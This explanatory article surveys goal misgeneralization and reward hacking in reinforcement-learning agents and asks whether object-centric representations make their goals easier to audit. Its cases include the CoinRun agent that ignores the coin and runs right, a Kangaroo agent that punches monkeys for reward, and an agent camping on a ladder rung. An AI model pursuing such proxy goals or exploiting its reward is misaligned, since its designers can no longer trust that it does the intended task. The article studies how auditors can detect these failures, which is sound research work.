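# Do object-centric state representations make an agent's goals easier to audit?

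## Goals, audits and object-centric states

An object-centric state representation describes a situation to a machine-learning agent as a list of separate objects with properties, such as a ball at one position and a paddle at another. Most agents receive raw pixels instead. Both kinds of agent are trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. Such programs sometimes become good at something other than what their designers wanted, and this can be hard to notice from outside. A goal audit is an attempt to establish what an agent pursues, using evidence that could have contradicted the conclusion. Several research groups hope that audits get easier when the agent's decisions refer to named objects.

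### The basic terms in one maze

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, train agents in a maze, an 8 × 8 grid of floor and wall containing one object, such as a red cross. The *agent* is the program that moves through the maze. On each turn it takes one of four *actions* (up, down, left or right), and if it moves into a wall, it stays where it was. The *state* is the current position of the agent, the object and the walls. The *reward* is a number that follows each action, here +1 for reaching the object and −0.1 for any other move, which penalises delay. The episode ends when the agent reaches the object or after 200 steps.

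A *policy* is the learned rule that maps each state to an action, or to a probability for each action. Training adjusts the policy to raise the expected sum of rewards, usually with later rewards counting for less:

$$V^{R}(\pi)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}R(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})\Big],\qquad 0<\gamma<1$$

Here π is the policy, R the reward, s and a the state and action at step t, and γ the discount on later rewards.

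Brown and Young's agents receive each state as a 128 × 128 colour image, or 49,152 numbers. A person can read an object-centric version of the same state, which consists of a few entries for the agent and the cross (agent at column 2, row 5; red cross at column 7, row 1) and a list of walls.

Suppose the agent now reaches the red cross every time. "Go to the red cross", "go to anything red" and "go to any cross" would all have earned it the same rewards, so we can't tell from its training record which one it is following. From here on, an agent's *goal* means the outcome its behaviour keeps bringing about when circumstances change. An agent can have a goal in this sense without storing it internally or wanting anything. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) similarly defines a goal as a task that the behaviour can be viewed as solving well.

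### CoinRun

The standard demonstration of an agent with a wrong goal uses CoinRun, a simple platform game that Karl Cobbe and colleagues designed for *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018). The character starts at the far left, a single coin lies at the far right, and touching any obstacle in between is fatal. The coin is the only source of reward. A generator produces a practically unlimited supply of levels, so an agent cannot succeed by memorising a few of them.

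Koch, Langosco and colleagues (2021) used the game to test an agent's goals in *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They trained the agent from pixels for 200 million time steps on 100,000 levels, all with the coin at the end. When they moved the coin to random, reachable places, the agent still cleared the obstacles and dodged the enemies, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. They later retitled the paper *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, taking the term from Shah and colleagues, and the result is now usually cited under that title.

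*Goal misgeneralization* means that an agent stays competent in new situations but pursues a goal that only coincided with the intended one during training. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, put this in symbols. Let R be the intended reward, R′ some other reward, and π with a superscript the policy that maximises that reward. Over the training environments E and the new environments E′, the learned policy π satisfies

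$$\pi|_{E}\approx\pi^{R'}|_{E}\approx\pi^{R}|_{E},\qquad \pi|_{E'}\approx\pi^{R'}|_{E'}\not\approx\pi^{R}|_{E'}$$

In CoinRun, R pays for the coin and R′ pays for reaching the right-hand end. The two agree on every training level.

Armstrong and colleagues also repeated the experiment, and their numbers are a warning about scores. On 50,000 levels with the coin moved, the trained agent collected it 59.13% of the time, which looks like a partial success. A baseline that cycled at random between moving right, jumping right and moving down-right collected it 55.50% of the time. The agent was mostly bumping into coins on its way. To settle the matter the group had to watch it play, and found it jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin in plain view behind it. (The paper promotes a proprietary remedy from the company Aligned AI, but these two figures don't involve the remedy.)

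Even "reach the end of the level" is a loose description of the agent's goal. The agent in Koch and colleagues' experiment had an actor, which chooses actions, and a critic, which estimates how much reward lies ahead. Across 950 images, the critic's estimate was much higher at the end of a level, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference. The researchers then made the end wall permeable. If the actor had shared the critic's preference, it would have stopped at the wall, but in all 114 cases it went through and kept moving right.

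How much variety in training prevents this? Koch and colleagues placed the coin at random in 0, 2, 3, 6 or 11% of training levels, and the failure became rarer as the share rose. In recordings posted as *coinrun videos*, an agent that trained with the coin anywhere in the last fifth of the level goes for the coin wherever it lies. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, read the earlier result as showing that 2% was enough for CoinRun, and then found harder cases. They call a level θ *non-distinguishing* when every policy that is best for the wrong goal is also best for the right one:

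$$\arg\max_{\pi}V^{R'}(\pi;\theta)\subseteq\arg\max_{\pi}V^{R}(\pi;\theta)$$

A level where this fails is *distinguishing*, like a CoinRun level with the coin halfway along. In two of their three grid-worlds, ordinary training on a fixed mix of levels kept producing the wrong goal until about 10% of the levels were distinguishing; in the third, 1% was enough. The agents observed a 15 × 15 grid of true-or-false entries in several layers, rather than pictures, and the wrong goal still formed. So we should not expect structured states to prevent the problem by themselves, and the case for using them is that they might make it visible.

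### Three findings that go by one name

Papers use "misalignment" for at least three different discoveries about an agent, and an auditor needs different evidence for each.

Sometimes a policy reaches the right outcome by relying on a *shortcut*, a feature that was correlated with the relevant one in training. Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek (2023), in *Bad Habits*, built a maze in which the agent receives a green or purple signal at the start and must walk to the goal of the same colour at the far end. It earns +1 for the matching goal and −1 for the other. In principle, it has to remember the signal all the way. But once it has settled on one path for green and another for purple, it can infer the correct goal from its location and forget the signal. When the researchers added a patch of ice that pushes the agent from one path to the other, the agents could no longer choose the correct goal. *Breaking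 Habits* (2025) describes such habits as effective only on the trajectories the agent typically follows. In Pong, agents can similarly learn to track the opponent's paddle instead of the ball, as Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) report in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*. To establish that a policy relies on a shortcut, one has to break the correlation while leaving the task intact, and show that the agent's choices follow the cue.

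In other cases the reward itself favours an outcome nobody intended. The manual of the Atari game Kangaroo describes a mother climbing to rescue her joey, but punching monkeys on the bottom floor yields more cumulative reward, and agents tend to learn to do that. A learned reward function can have the same fault. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) recounts an experiment by Ibarz and colleagues on the game Montezuma's Revenge, in which the learned reward function rewarded the agent for reaching the top rung of a ladder on the way to a key. The agent stayed on the top rung indefinitely. An auditor can find evidence of this fault using the training environment alone, by comparing the reward for the unintended behaviour with the reward for the intended one. Koch and colleagues explain in a footnote how to distinguish this fault from misgeneralization. Behaviour that stems from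 a bad reward still scores highly on that reward, whereas a misgeneralizing agent scores poorly on it.

CoinRun belongs to neither group, since its reward was correct and the agent learned a different goal anyway. This kind of failure is the hardest to establish. Shah and colleagues require that the agent do well in training and badly in the new setting, that it visibly keep its skills there, and that its new behaviour be close to optimal for some non-trivial task. The agent must also be capable of the intended task in the new setting, because otherwise the failure is one of ability. A goal that meets these conditions may not be clear-cut. In their Monster Gridworld, agents earn reward for apples, lose it when monsters catch them, and can pick up shields for protection. An agent trained only on 25-step episodes, in which monsters are nearly always present, kept collecting shields after it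 had destroyed all the monsters. It also collected some apples, so its goal lay somewhere between "shields always" and "shields when there is danger".

Koch and colleagues also tried to distinguish a wrong goal from a loss of skill by calculation. In a 20 × 20 grid, they estimated whether a path was more likely to come from an agent heading for a particular square or from a fixed mechanical rule. Paths that led reliably to the wrong square had a 0.9999 probability of being goal-directed, while paths from a policy that had lost its skill had a probability of 0.0674. The calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments.

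The boundary between a wrong cue and a wrong goal is less sharp than these definitions suggest. Abdel Sadek and colleagues mark it by distinguishing shortcut reward functions from shortcut policies, but the permeable wall makes the CoinRun agent look as if it moves right out of habit. The stronger reason to attribute a goal to it is that "it is heading right" predicts what it will do across thousands of unfamiliar levels, while no comparable description helps with an agent that the ice has pushed off its path.

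### Three kinds of structured state

Slots are the least supervised kind of object-centric state. A *slot* is one of several vectors in a neural network, each meant to describe one object. The network learns to divide an image among them, usually without labels, through methods such as slot attention. *Object-Centric World Models for Causality-Aware Reinforcement Learning* (2025) builds on this work with models that predict what happens next. Training doesn't specify which slot should hold the ball, or which number in that slot should stand for its height, so an auditor has to label them afterwards.

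A *symbolic feature* is a named quantity, such as an object's position or the distance between two objects. In games, these features can come straight from the program. *JAXtari* (Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues, 2026) rewrites more than 45 Atari games so that an agent can receive positions and velocities directly, without internal variables such as respawn counters that a player never sees. The feature names are then about as trustworthy as the game's code. Much current work starts with such features already available. For example, *Interpretable Meta-Policies for Neural Decision Making* (2026), which aims to keep an agent's high-level goals interpretable, assumes that the objects and their attributes have already been extracted. Where there is no game code, another component has to turn images into symbols, as in *Human-Allied Relational Reinforcement Learning* (2025), and that component's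 mistakes carry over into the audit.

A *concept bottleneck* is a layer of human-named concepts through which all information is supposed to pass before the decision. One function turns the input x into concept values c, and a second turns c into the output, with no access to x. The Pong and Kangaroo work used a chain of such layers: objects and their properties, then relations such as distance and speed, then a decision tree that picks the action. These layers carried symbolic features, so the categories of concept bottleneck and symbolic features overlap. People usually have to choose the concepts beforehand. *CDE* (2025) criticizes earlier systems for this requirement, and *Selecting Decision-Relevant Concepts in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tries to remove it by automating the choice.

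### The hope, and four questions to test it

The CoinRun agent illustrates the appeal of object-centric states. Koch and colleagues computed maps of which pixels influenced the critic's estimate. The maps highlighted the end wall at least as much as the coin, and from them alone the researchers could conclude only that the wall appeared to matter more and that the coin might matter somewhat. If the same agent had a state that listed the coin's position, and a policy written as rules over that list, an auditor could check the rules for the coin. If no rule mentioned the coin, directly or through some quantity computed from it, the agent could not be steering towards it. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) presents a similar real case. Its agent trained in a grid with lava where the target was always in the top right corner. Because the policy was a decision tree, the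 researchers could see that the agent had learned to solve that one layout and not to find the target. They then confirmed this by moving the target and the lava.

The hope for object-centric states is that people can check a policy in human terms if it is written in those terms. This depends on four conditions, each of which could fail while the others hold.

The labels may be misleading, because a unit named "coin position" may also carry information about the wall. Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025) argue in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* that the usual design does not prevent this, because training a unit to predict a concept does not stop it from encoding other information. Such extra information is called *leakage* when the decision can use it. With leakage, a rule that mentions only the coin could still lead the agent to the wall.

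A tree over named features may still be hard for people to read, since it can have hundreds of branches. The people who spotted the Pong shortcut had built the agent themselves, so a fairer test would be to show the policy to readers who don't know the answer and ask them which of several known goals the agent was trained on, or where its rules are wrong.

A reading of an agent's rules is evidence about its goal to the extent that it predicts what the agent will do in new situations where the possible goals lead to different behaviour. On every ordinary CoinRun level, the coin is at the end, so "move towards the coin" and "move towards the end" lead to the same behaviour. A reader can pick the wrong one from rules that fit both, and only levels that separate the coin from the end can show the mistake.

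Behavioural tests can already reveal a fair amount about the goals of an agent that works from pixels. Brown and Young trained 108 agents from images and tested them without interpreting their networks. They put each agent in mazes with two objects at a time, covering all 276 pairings of 24 objects with 100 episodes per pairing, and recorded which object it reached first. From these counts they fitted one score per object, and the scores correctly predicted the more frequent choice in 89.73% of the pairings they had held back. The tests also showed that shape generally influenced the agents' choices more than colour. An auditor can run the same tests on an object-centric agent, so its readable state helps only if reading it catches wrong goals that such tests miss, or catches them with fewer tests.

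## Choosing the state representation

By choosing what the agent's state will contain before training begins, designers determine much of what an auditor can later read. For example, a rule can refer to the coin only if the state has an entry for it. These entries can come from the game's program, a network that learns to split images into parts, or a list of concepts written by a person, and each source omits different information.

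### Reading objects out of the game

An Atari 2600 game stores information about its objects in 128 bytes of memory. *OCAtari* (Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues, 2023) introduces a software package that runs Atari games and uses this memory to list the objects in every frame. Each entry gives an object's category, x and y position, width, height and colour, and some also include an orientation or a value, such as the level of an oxygen bar.

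The bytes in a game's memory have no labels, and several can jointly encode one value, as they do for the player's position in Kangaroo. To decode a game, the researchers had people, random agents and trained agents play it while a simple vision program tracked the objects by colour and rough location. They looked for bytes that correlated with an object's position, and changed bytes by hand to see what moved on the screen. People wrote the resulting translation from memory to names one game at a time, and by early 2024 it covered 44 games.

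To check the translation, the group compared it with the vision program, counting a match when both placed an object's centre within 5 pixels of the same point. The translation's F1 score, which penalises both missed and spurious objects, averaged 93.9 out of 100 on seven games. Two neural networks that discover objects without labels averaged 77.3 and 31.5 on the same games. Some of the remaining disagreement arises without either method being wrong. In Ms. Pacman, the memory method keeps listing ghosts while they blink off the screen and the vision program can't find them. An agent that uses this state may therefore have information that no player can see, and an auditor who compares it with a pixel-based agent should allow for that.

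The definition of an object is a more serious restriction. OCAtari defines objects as elements that are small relative to the agent and that the agent can interact with, so mazes and walls count as background. This does little harm in Pong, where an agent can learn where the boundaries are, but an agent in Ms. Pacman may struggle without the maze. For a goal audit, the restriction matters even when the agent plays well. Under this definition, a CoinRun state would list the coin and the enemies but probably not the end wall, which is where the misgeneralizing agent was heading. The agent's rules could refer to the wall only indirectly, for instance by choosing "right" at every position, and the auditor would have to guess what the agent was heading for.

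Agents seem to lose little performance when they use object-centric representations. On eight Atari games, agents that received only the objects' positions in the last two frames scored at least as well as agents that worked from pixels.

### Slot attention, step by step

Most environments don't have a memory that someone can decode. *Object-Centric Learning with Slot Attention* (Locatello, Weissenborn and colleagues, 2020) introduced slot attention, which learns to divide an image into parts without labels. A convolutional network first turns the image into N feature vectors, each describing a region. Slot attention then summarises these vectors in K slots, with K chosen in advance by the designer.

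The slots start as random draws from a single bell-shaped distribution, whose mean and spread the network learns. The method then compares every feature vector with every slot:

$$M=\frac{1}{\sqrt{D}}\,k(\text{inputs})\,q(\text{slots})^{\top}$$

Here k and q are learned linear maps into a common space with D dimensions, and the entry M with indices i and j is high when feature i fits slot j. A softmax over the slots turns these scores into shares:

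$$\text{attn}_{i,j}=\frac{e^{M_{i,j}}}{\sum_{l}e^{M_{i,l}}}$$

For each feature, the shares of all the slots add up to 1, so one slot's share can grow only if another's shrinks. With two slots and scores of 2 and 0, for example, the shares are 0.88 and 0.12. Attention layers more commonly normalise over the inputs, which would allow every slot to attend to the same conspicuous object and ignore the rest of the image.

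Each slot then receives a weighted mean of the features, using a third learned map v:

$$W_{i,j}=\frac{\text{attn}_{i,j}}{\sum_{l}\text{attn}_{l,j}},\qquad \text{update}_j=\sum_{i}W_{i,j}\,v(\text{input}_i)$$

Finally, a small recurrent network combines the update with the slot's previous value. The cycle then repeats with the new slots, and the original experiments ran it three times. A slot that has picked up part of the ball usually matches the rest of the ball better in the next round, so the division between slots becomes sharper.

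The model learns by reconstructing images. A decoder turns each slot into a picture and a mask, then blends the pictures. Training reduces the difference between the blend and the original image. On three sets of simple computer-generated scenes, the resulting groups of pixels matched the true objects with scores between 91.3 and 99.5 out of 100, excluding the background.

Nothing in this procedure refers to a ball or a paddle. Locatello and colleagues also prove a property that explains why an auditor can't simply look up which slot is which:

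$$\text{SlotAttention}(\pi_i\cdot\text{inputs},\ \pi_s\cdot\text{slots})=\pi_s\cdot\text{SlotAttention}(\text{inputs},\text{slots})$$

The two πs stand for arbitrary reorderings. Shuffling the image features doesn't change the output, and shuffling the starting slots shuffles the output slots in the same way. Since all slots share the same parameters and start from the same distribution, the ball can end up in slot 2 on one run and in slot 5 on the next. This is intentional because it lets any slot hold any object, but it also means that "slot 2 is the ball" can be true only of a particular run, not of the network in general.

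An agent that acts over time needs each object to stay in the same slot more consistently. To encourage this within an episode, Vakhitov, Ugadiarov and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Object-Centric Models for Planning with Monte Carlo Tree Search*, start each frame's slots from the previous frame's values. Each slot is still an unnamed vector, and someone has to label examples to name it. In one of Locatello and colleagues' experiments, a second network predicts properties such as shape and colour from each slot. Since nobody knows which slot belongs with which labelled object, the Hungarian algorithm chooses the pairing with the lowest total error.

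Dedhia and Jha (2024) object in *Neural Slot Interpreters* that this pairing allows only one object per slot. In their method, people describe a scene's objects and properties in a simple markup language, and the network learns to assign each description to the slot it fits best, so several descriptions can share a slot. Their example is a slot for an apple, which could stand for the fruit, the company or any round thing until annotations specify which. With either method, slots only postpone the labelling. The names also come from a trained predictor that can be wrong, and they cover only what the annotators thought to describe.

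### Hard and soft concept policies

With a concept bottleneck, a person chooses the vocabulary first and training teaches the network to fill in the values. Zabounidis, Campbell and colleagues (2023), in *Concept Learning for Interpretable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, tried this on robots playing tag, where one team defends a location and the other tries to reach it. Each defender's policy has the form

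$$x=g(o),\qquad \pi(a\mid o)=f\big([\,c(x),\,r(x)\,]\big)$$

The function g extracts features x from the observation o, c(x) holds the predicted concept values, and f chooses an action a. The term r(x) is a *residual channel*, an unlabelled path that carries other information to the decision. A *soft* concept policy has a residual channel, and a *hard* one does not. The concepts are whether an opponent is within tagging range, which opponent to pursue, what strategy the attackers are following, and the relative position and orientation of each opponent. During training, a program supplies the true concept values, and a penalty for wrong predictions is added to the usual reward objective.

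In simulated games with two robots on each side, the hard policies won 83% of the time, the soft policies 51%, and policies without concepts 19%. The gap between the hard and soft policies does not show that a residual channel harms performance, because the soft policies also lacked the position and orientation concepts. In a further experiment, a hard policy limited to the soft policies' shorter list of concepts won only 23% of the time, so adding the residual channel to that list raised the win rate by 28 percentage points. This estimate is rough, since each figure rests on two training runs and the soft runs varied widely, but it suggests that much of the soft policies' skill depended on information that an auditor could not find in the concept values.

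The same problem appeared when the researchers moved the policies to real robots. Over 20 games, correcting the concept values at every step raised the hard policy's win rate from 25% to 95% but lowered the soft policy's from 10% to zero. Zabounidis and colleagues attribute the difference to position and orientation, which mattered most but couldn't be corrected in the soft policy. They also suggest that a policy becomes less interpretable as its residual channel grows, but leave that to future work.

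A designer thus has to choose between a policy that is easier to read and one that tolerates gaps in the vocabulary. For an audit the hard policy is preferable as long as it performs well, because a poor score at least warns the designer that the list is incomplete. A residual channel can make up for the gap without anyone noticing it. (Even a hard policy can smuggle extra information through its concept values, which is the leakage problem.)

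### SCoBots: objects, relations, action

The agent in which Delfosse and colleagues spotted the Pong shortcut is a Successive Concept Bottleneck Agent, or SCoBot. It splits the policy into three parts:

$$s\xrightarrow{\ \omega\ }\Omega\xrightarrow{\ \mu\ }\Gamma\xrightarrow{\ \rho\ }a$$

The object extractor ω turns the recent frames s into a list of objects Ω with their properties. The experiments used OCAtari for this step. The relation extractor μ then applies a fixed set of human-written functions, which compute properties and relations such as the distance between two objects along one axis, an object's velocity, or the name of its colour. Their outputs form the list of relations Γ, and the action selector ρ uses these to pick an action a.

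The researchers first train ρ as a small neural network for 20 million frames. They then use an algorithm called VIPER to train a decision tree that imitates the network, a step known as *distillation*. Auditors read the tree. In one Skiing position, the tree steers right because the signed horizontal distance between the skier and the left flag is greater than 15 pixels. The design also allows a "residual link" from the objects straight to the action selector. This link carries only named properties such as height, unlike the residual channel in the tag game.

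People can guide a SCoBot by deleting concepts they consider irrelevant or by adding rewards based on the named relations. The table gives average scores with and without this guidance, alongside those of an agent that learned from pixels with the same algorithm and amount of play.

| Game | SCoBot, no guidance | SCoBot, guided | Pixel agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 5,080 | 5,043 | 2,127 |
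| Bowling | 106.6 | 137.4 | 102.2 |
| Boxing | 97.1 | 69.0 | 90.3 |
| Freeway | 32.8 | 32.9 | 33.6 |
| Kangaroo | 2,777 | 4,050 | 790 |
| Pong | 17.2 | 17.5 | 16.4 |
| Seaquest | 1,055 | 2,411 | 837 |
| Skiing | −23,004 | −6,530 | −23,004 |
| Tennis | 2.4 | 0.0 | −0.9 |

Delfosse and colleagues conclude that SCoBots perform at least on par with pixel agents in all nine games. The unguided scores broadly support this. The guided scores are a less fair comparison because the Kangaroo and Skiing agents received extra rewards. In Boxing, the guided agent did clearly worse than the pixel agent, although Delfosse and colleagues count the game as a success. It is also unclear whether the scores come from the trees or from the networks that the trees imitate.

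The pixel agents were also a weak baseline. In an older configuration of the same games, the researchers' own pixel agent scored 13,297 on Kangaroo and 10,433 on Asterix, far above anything in the table, but they give no SCoBot scores for that configuration. The experiment shows that an agent can learn these games reasonably well from named objects and relations, but not how much lower it would score than a strong pixel agent.

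OCAtari's object lists are nearly perfect, so the researchers simulated a poorer detector by dropping each object with 5% probability and adding random position errors with a standard deviation of 3 pixels on each axis. Agents trained under these conditions did about as well as before on every game except Kangaroo. However, these agents used the neural action selector, so the test doesn't show that a decision tree would perform as well or stay readable. The simulated errors were also random, whereas a real detector may fail repeatedly on the same object, and a policy could learn to rely on those failures.

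In the other test, the researchers removed the relations and left only the objects' properties. The neural agents got noticeably worse on one game, Seaquest, while the trees got worse on six of the nine. This is because a network can work out a distance from two positions, but each branch of a tree compares one number with a threshold. A tree given separate heights needs many branches, one for each range of paddle positions, to express "the ball is above the paddle". Making the policy readable therefore requires choosing the relations as well as listing the objects.

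### Agents that learn their own objects

Unlike SCoBots, agents built on slots have to find objects in images, and for some time it was unclear whether the benefits justified the effort. Yoon, Wu and colleagues (2023) designed a set of tasks to test this in *An Investigation into Pre-Training Object-Centric Representations for Reinforcement Learning*. Slots pre-trained on images helped a great deal when the agent had to compare objects, for example to find the odd one out. On other tasks, such as pushing an object to a goal, they did about as well as ordinary representations or worse.

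More recent agents add a world model, a network that predicts how the slots will change, so the agent can practise on predicted experience. One is STICA, from *Object-Centric World Models for Causality-Aware Reinforcement Learning*. On eight three-dimensional navigation and button-pressing tasks, its average score was 12.38, against 10.20 for DreamerV3, a leading agent that represents the whole image at once. On Yoon and colleagues' pushing task, STICA succeeded 33% of the time and DreamerV3 16%. When STICA's designers removed components one by one on two of the button-pressing tasks, they found that the slot-based world model alone brought only a marginal gain, and that much of the improvement came from an attention mechanism that learns which slots matter for the decision.

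Vakhitov and colleagues used this mechanism in COMET, an agent that searches through possible futures represented as slots. Early in training, COMET's average score over eight tasks was higher than that of the agents it was compared with, and it did best where it had to compare simple shapes. It did only moderately well on two tasks in which a robot arm handles a cube, probably because the slots sometimes merged the cube with the background. When this happens, an auditor would have no separate slot for the cube, the one object the task is about.

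Both agents come with maps of which slots receive the most weight. In STICA's maps, the network that estimates future reward concentrates on the target. The STICA paper describes the weights as causal influences that people can interpret. Vakhitov and colleagues more cautiously say that they should count only as learned relevance weights. Even then, a high weight doesn't show an auditor whether the agent is approaching an object or avoiding it.

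None of this work on slot-based agents tests whether people understand them better. Yoon and colleagues, STICA's designers, and Vakhitov and colleagues all measured rewards or success rates. Zabounidis and colleagues, the OCAtari researchers, and the SCoBots designers also did not ask outsiders to work out what goal an agent was pursuing. The evidence so far shows that structured agents can be competent, which is a precondition for auditing them in practice.

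### Letting an algorithm choose the concepts

Writing a vocabulary by hand takes expertise, and an algorithm can take over part of the work. *Selecting Decision-Relevant Concepts in Reinforcement Learning* starts from a bank of yes-or-no concepts, such as "the paddle is above the middle", and looks for the most useful few. The method asks which situations a chosen set of concepts would confuse. Let Q(s, a) be the reward that a reference policy expects after taking action a in state s, and let g(s) be the concept values in that state. The *abstraction error* is the largest difference in expected reward between two states that look identical in terms of the concepts:

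$$\epsilon(g)=\max_{s,s':\,g(s)=g(s')}\ \max_{a}\,|Q(s,a)-Q(s',a)|$$

When Q describes the best possible policy, using only these concepts reduces value by at most 2ε/(1−γ)². This guarantee is loose, because the loss could be 20,000 times the error ε at a typical discount γ of 0.99.

When given perfect values for a quarter of the available concepts, the method beat three simpler selection rules in four of five environments. Its margin over the best of these rules ranged from 5% in Boxing to 159% in CartPole, a game of balancing a pole. It did poorly in Pong, where the bank held 228 concepts. The researchers also simulated a person correcting wrong concept values, with no human participants. These corrections helped most with the concepts that the method had chosen.

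The objective can, though, leave out a concept that a goal audit needs. On ordinary CoinRun levels, "the coin is close" and "the end wall is close" are true at nearly the same moments. Once the algorithm has chosen one of them, adding the other separates almost no additional states, so the algorithm will tend to omit it when the number of concepts is limited. The resulting policy might perform perfectly in training and be easy to read, but an auditor would lack the concepts needed to distinguish the goal of reaching the coin from that of reaching the wall.

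Other methods let the network learn its own concepts. *Escaping Local Views* (Sun, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes ELV, a framework in which each agent in a team compresses its observations into a small number of unlabelled concepts and uses them to estimate the value of its actions. A decoder must be able to reconstruct the observation from the concepts, which ties them to something the agent can perceive. ELV matched or beat competing methods in several team games, including StarCraft battles, but its performance fell sharply on a complex map when it had only 8 concepts.

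Sun and colleagues label the concepts once the model has learned them. They measure how strongly each concept affects the reconstruction of each part of the observation, such as the state of a particular enemy, and then find the best overall matching between parts and concepts. The matching gives each part its own concept, so a concept that reflects several enemies at once would still receive a single label. As evidence that the concepts make sense, they offer plots and one StarCraft battle, in which concept 9, linked in that run to a specific enemy, became active as the team began a counter-attack. This makes the label plausible, but nobody tested whether a reader could use it to predict what the team would do next.

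### Comparing the options

For a goal audit, the vocabulary should be larger than the task requires. It needs entries for things the agent is supposed to ignore, such as the end wall in CoinRun, because a wrong goal may well refer to one of them. This is a reason to use symbolic features with explicit relations wherever the game's code is available, even if they make the tree bigger. Where only images are available, someone has to supply labels, either before training for a concept policy or after training for slots.

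| Representation | Who supplies the vocabulary | Labelling cost | Performance cost | What stays unreadable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symbolic features from game code (OCAtari) | Developers who decode the game | Manual work for each game, none for each image | None apparent on eight Atari games | Walls, mazes and other background; the policy, if it is a neural network |
| Symbolic features with relations and a tree (SCoBots) | Developers, who also write the relations | As above, plus the list of relations | Little against a weak pixel agent; unknown against a strong one | Background, and any tree too large to follow |
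| Slots (STICA, COMET) | Nobody, until annotators label examples | None for training; labelled scenes for naming | Depends on the task; worst where slots merge objects | Which object a slot holds and what its numbers mean |
| Hard concept policy | An expert | True concept values during training | Large if the list is incomplete (83% to 23% of tag games won) | Extra information inside the concept values |
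| Soft concept policy | An expert, with a shorter list | True values for fewer concepts | Smaller if the list is incomplete (51% won) | Everything in the residual channel |
| Automatically selected concepts | People or a language model propose; an algorithm chooses | A bank of candidates and a way to detect each | Depends on how many concepts the designer allows | Concepts that the algorithm dropped as redundant |
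| Discovered concepts (ELV) | The network, with names added later | None for training | None apparent in the team games, given enough concepts | Any meaning beyond the single attached label |

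## Checking that each slot or concept holds only what its label says

An auditor can learn something from a rule that uses "distance to coin" only if the number behind that name is the distance to the coin and nothing more. Features taken from the game's own code usually meet this condition. A learned concept or slot may also contain other information, because training rarely penalises the extra content.

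### How a correct value can carry extra information

In an invented example, an agent collects coins in rooms with grey or brown walls. One unit in its network should give the distance to the coin in whole tiles. When the coin is six tiles away, the unit's value is 6.00 in a grey room and 6.04 in a brown one, and the same gap of 0.04 appears at every other distance. Anyone who checks the unit by rounding its value will get the correct distance every time. But the part of the network that chooses actions receives the unrounded value, so the agent can walk to the coin in grey rooms and past it in brown ones. If the policy is a decision tree, the condition "distance to coin > 6.02" tests wall colour when the coin is six tiles away, but a reader might take the decimals for an arbitrary cut-off.

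Leakage is present in a unit when

$$I(Z;X\mid C)=H(Z\mid C)-H(Z\mid X,C)>0$$

Here X is the whole input (the picture of the room), C is the true value of the concept, and Z is the value in the unit. H(Z|C) is the average uncertainty about Z, in bits, for someone who knows C. H(Z|X,C) is the uncertainty that remains once that person also sees the picture. The difference, I(Z;X|C), is the information about the picture that the unit carries beyond its concept. Suppose half of the rooms are brown at every distance. Someone who knows only that the coin is six tiles away has one bit of uncertainty about whether the unit's value is 6.00 or 6.04. Seeing the picture removes that uncertainty, so the unit leaks 1 bit.

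By this definition, ordinary mistakes count as leakage. If a unit outputs 5 instead of 6 whenever an enemy covers part of the coin, its value depends on the enemy as well as the distance. Almost every learned unit will therefore leak a little, so an auditor has to find out how much it leaks and whether the policy uses the extra information.

The measured leakage also depends on the situations the auditor tests. For example, if the coin in CoinRun always lies one tile before the end wall, a unit that computes the distance to the wall minus one will always equal the distance to the coin. H(Z|C) and the leakage are then both zero, although the unit tracks the wrong object. The leakage becomes positive only on levels where the coin is somewhere else, so an auditor who measures it only on training levels like these could approve this unit.

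### Scores for leakage

Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, propose two scores that researchers can compute from a trained model's outputs. They study classifiers, which use concepts to predict a label y, such as a bird's species. The concepts-task leakage score for concept i compares the predicted concept value, ĉ, with the true one, c:

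$$\text{CTL}_i=\max\left(0,\ \frac{I(\hat c_i;y)-I(c_i;y)}{H(y)}\right)$$

I(ĉ;y) is the information that the predicted value gives about the label, and dividing by the label's uncertainty, H(y), keeps the score between 0 and 1. An agent has no correct label, but an auditor could use the policy's chosen action as y. Suppose the wall colour alone decides whether the agent in the coin example approaches the coin, and the agent approaches it half the time. The true distance then gives 0 bits of information about the action and the unit's value gives 1 bit, so the score is 1, the maximum.

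The interconcept leakage score measures whether two predicted concepts are more closely related than the true concepts are. It first divides the information that two quantities a and b share by an average of their own uncertainties:

$$N(a,b)=\frac{I(a;b)}{\sqrt{H(a)\,H(b)}}$$

The score is the amount by which this figure is higher for the predicted concepts i and j than for the true ones:

$$\text{ICL}_{ij}=\max\big(0,\ N(\hat c_i,\hat c_j)-N(c_i,c_j)\big)$$

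The unit labeled "enemy nearby" might also contain a faint copy of the distance to the coin. Such copies can help a network by giving it a backup when one of its predictions is poor. But they complicate an audit, because an auditor who overwrites "distance to coin" to see what changes will leave the copy in place.

Ordinary accuracy figures may show none of this. Parisini and colleagues trained two models on pictures of simple 3D shapes, and both had concept and task accuracies of 100.0%. They then replaced every predicted concept with its true value, which should not reduce task accuracy. One model's accuracy didn't change, but the other's fell to 67 percentage points below what the true concepts allow.

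The two scores predict fairly well which models will fail in this way. Across eight experimental settings, the correlation between the concepts-task score and the loss of accuracy ranged from 0.49 to 0.84 and was statistically significant in all eight. The interconcept score's correlation ranged from 0.41 to 0.86 and was significant in five. The correlation for an older measure, the Oracle Impurity Score, ranged from −0.06 to 0.82. Both new scores did worst on medical photographs of skin lesions, where the concepts-task score accounted for only about a quarter of the variation between models. None of the eight settings involved an agent. The scores look useful for ranking several versions of a model, but a low score on one policy would be weak grounds for trusting its labels.

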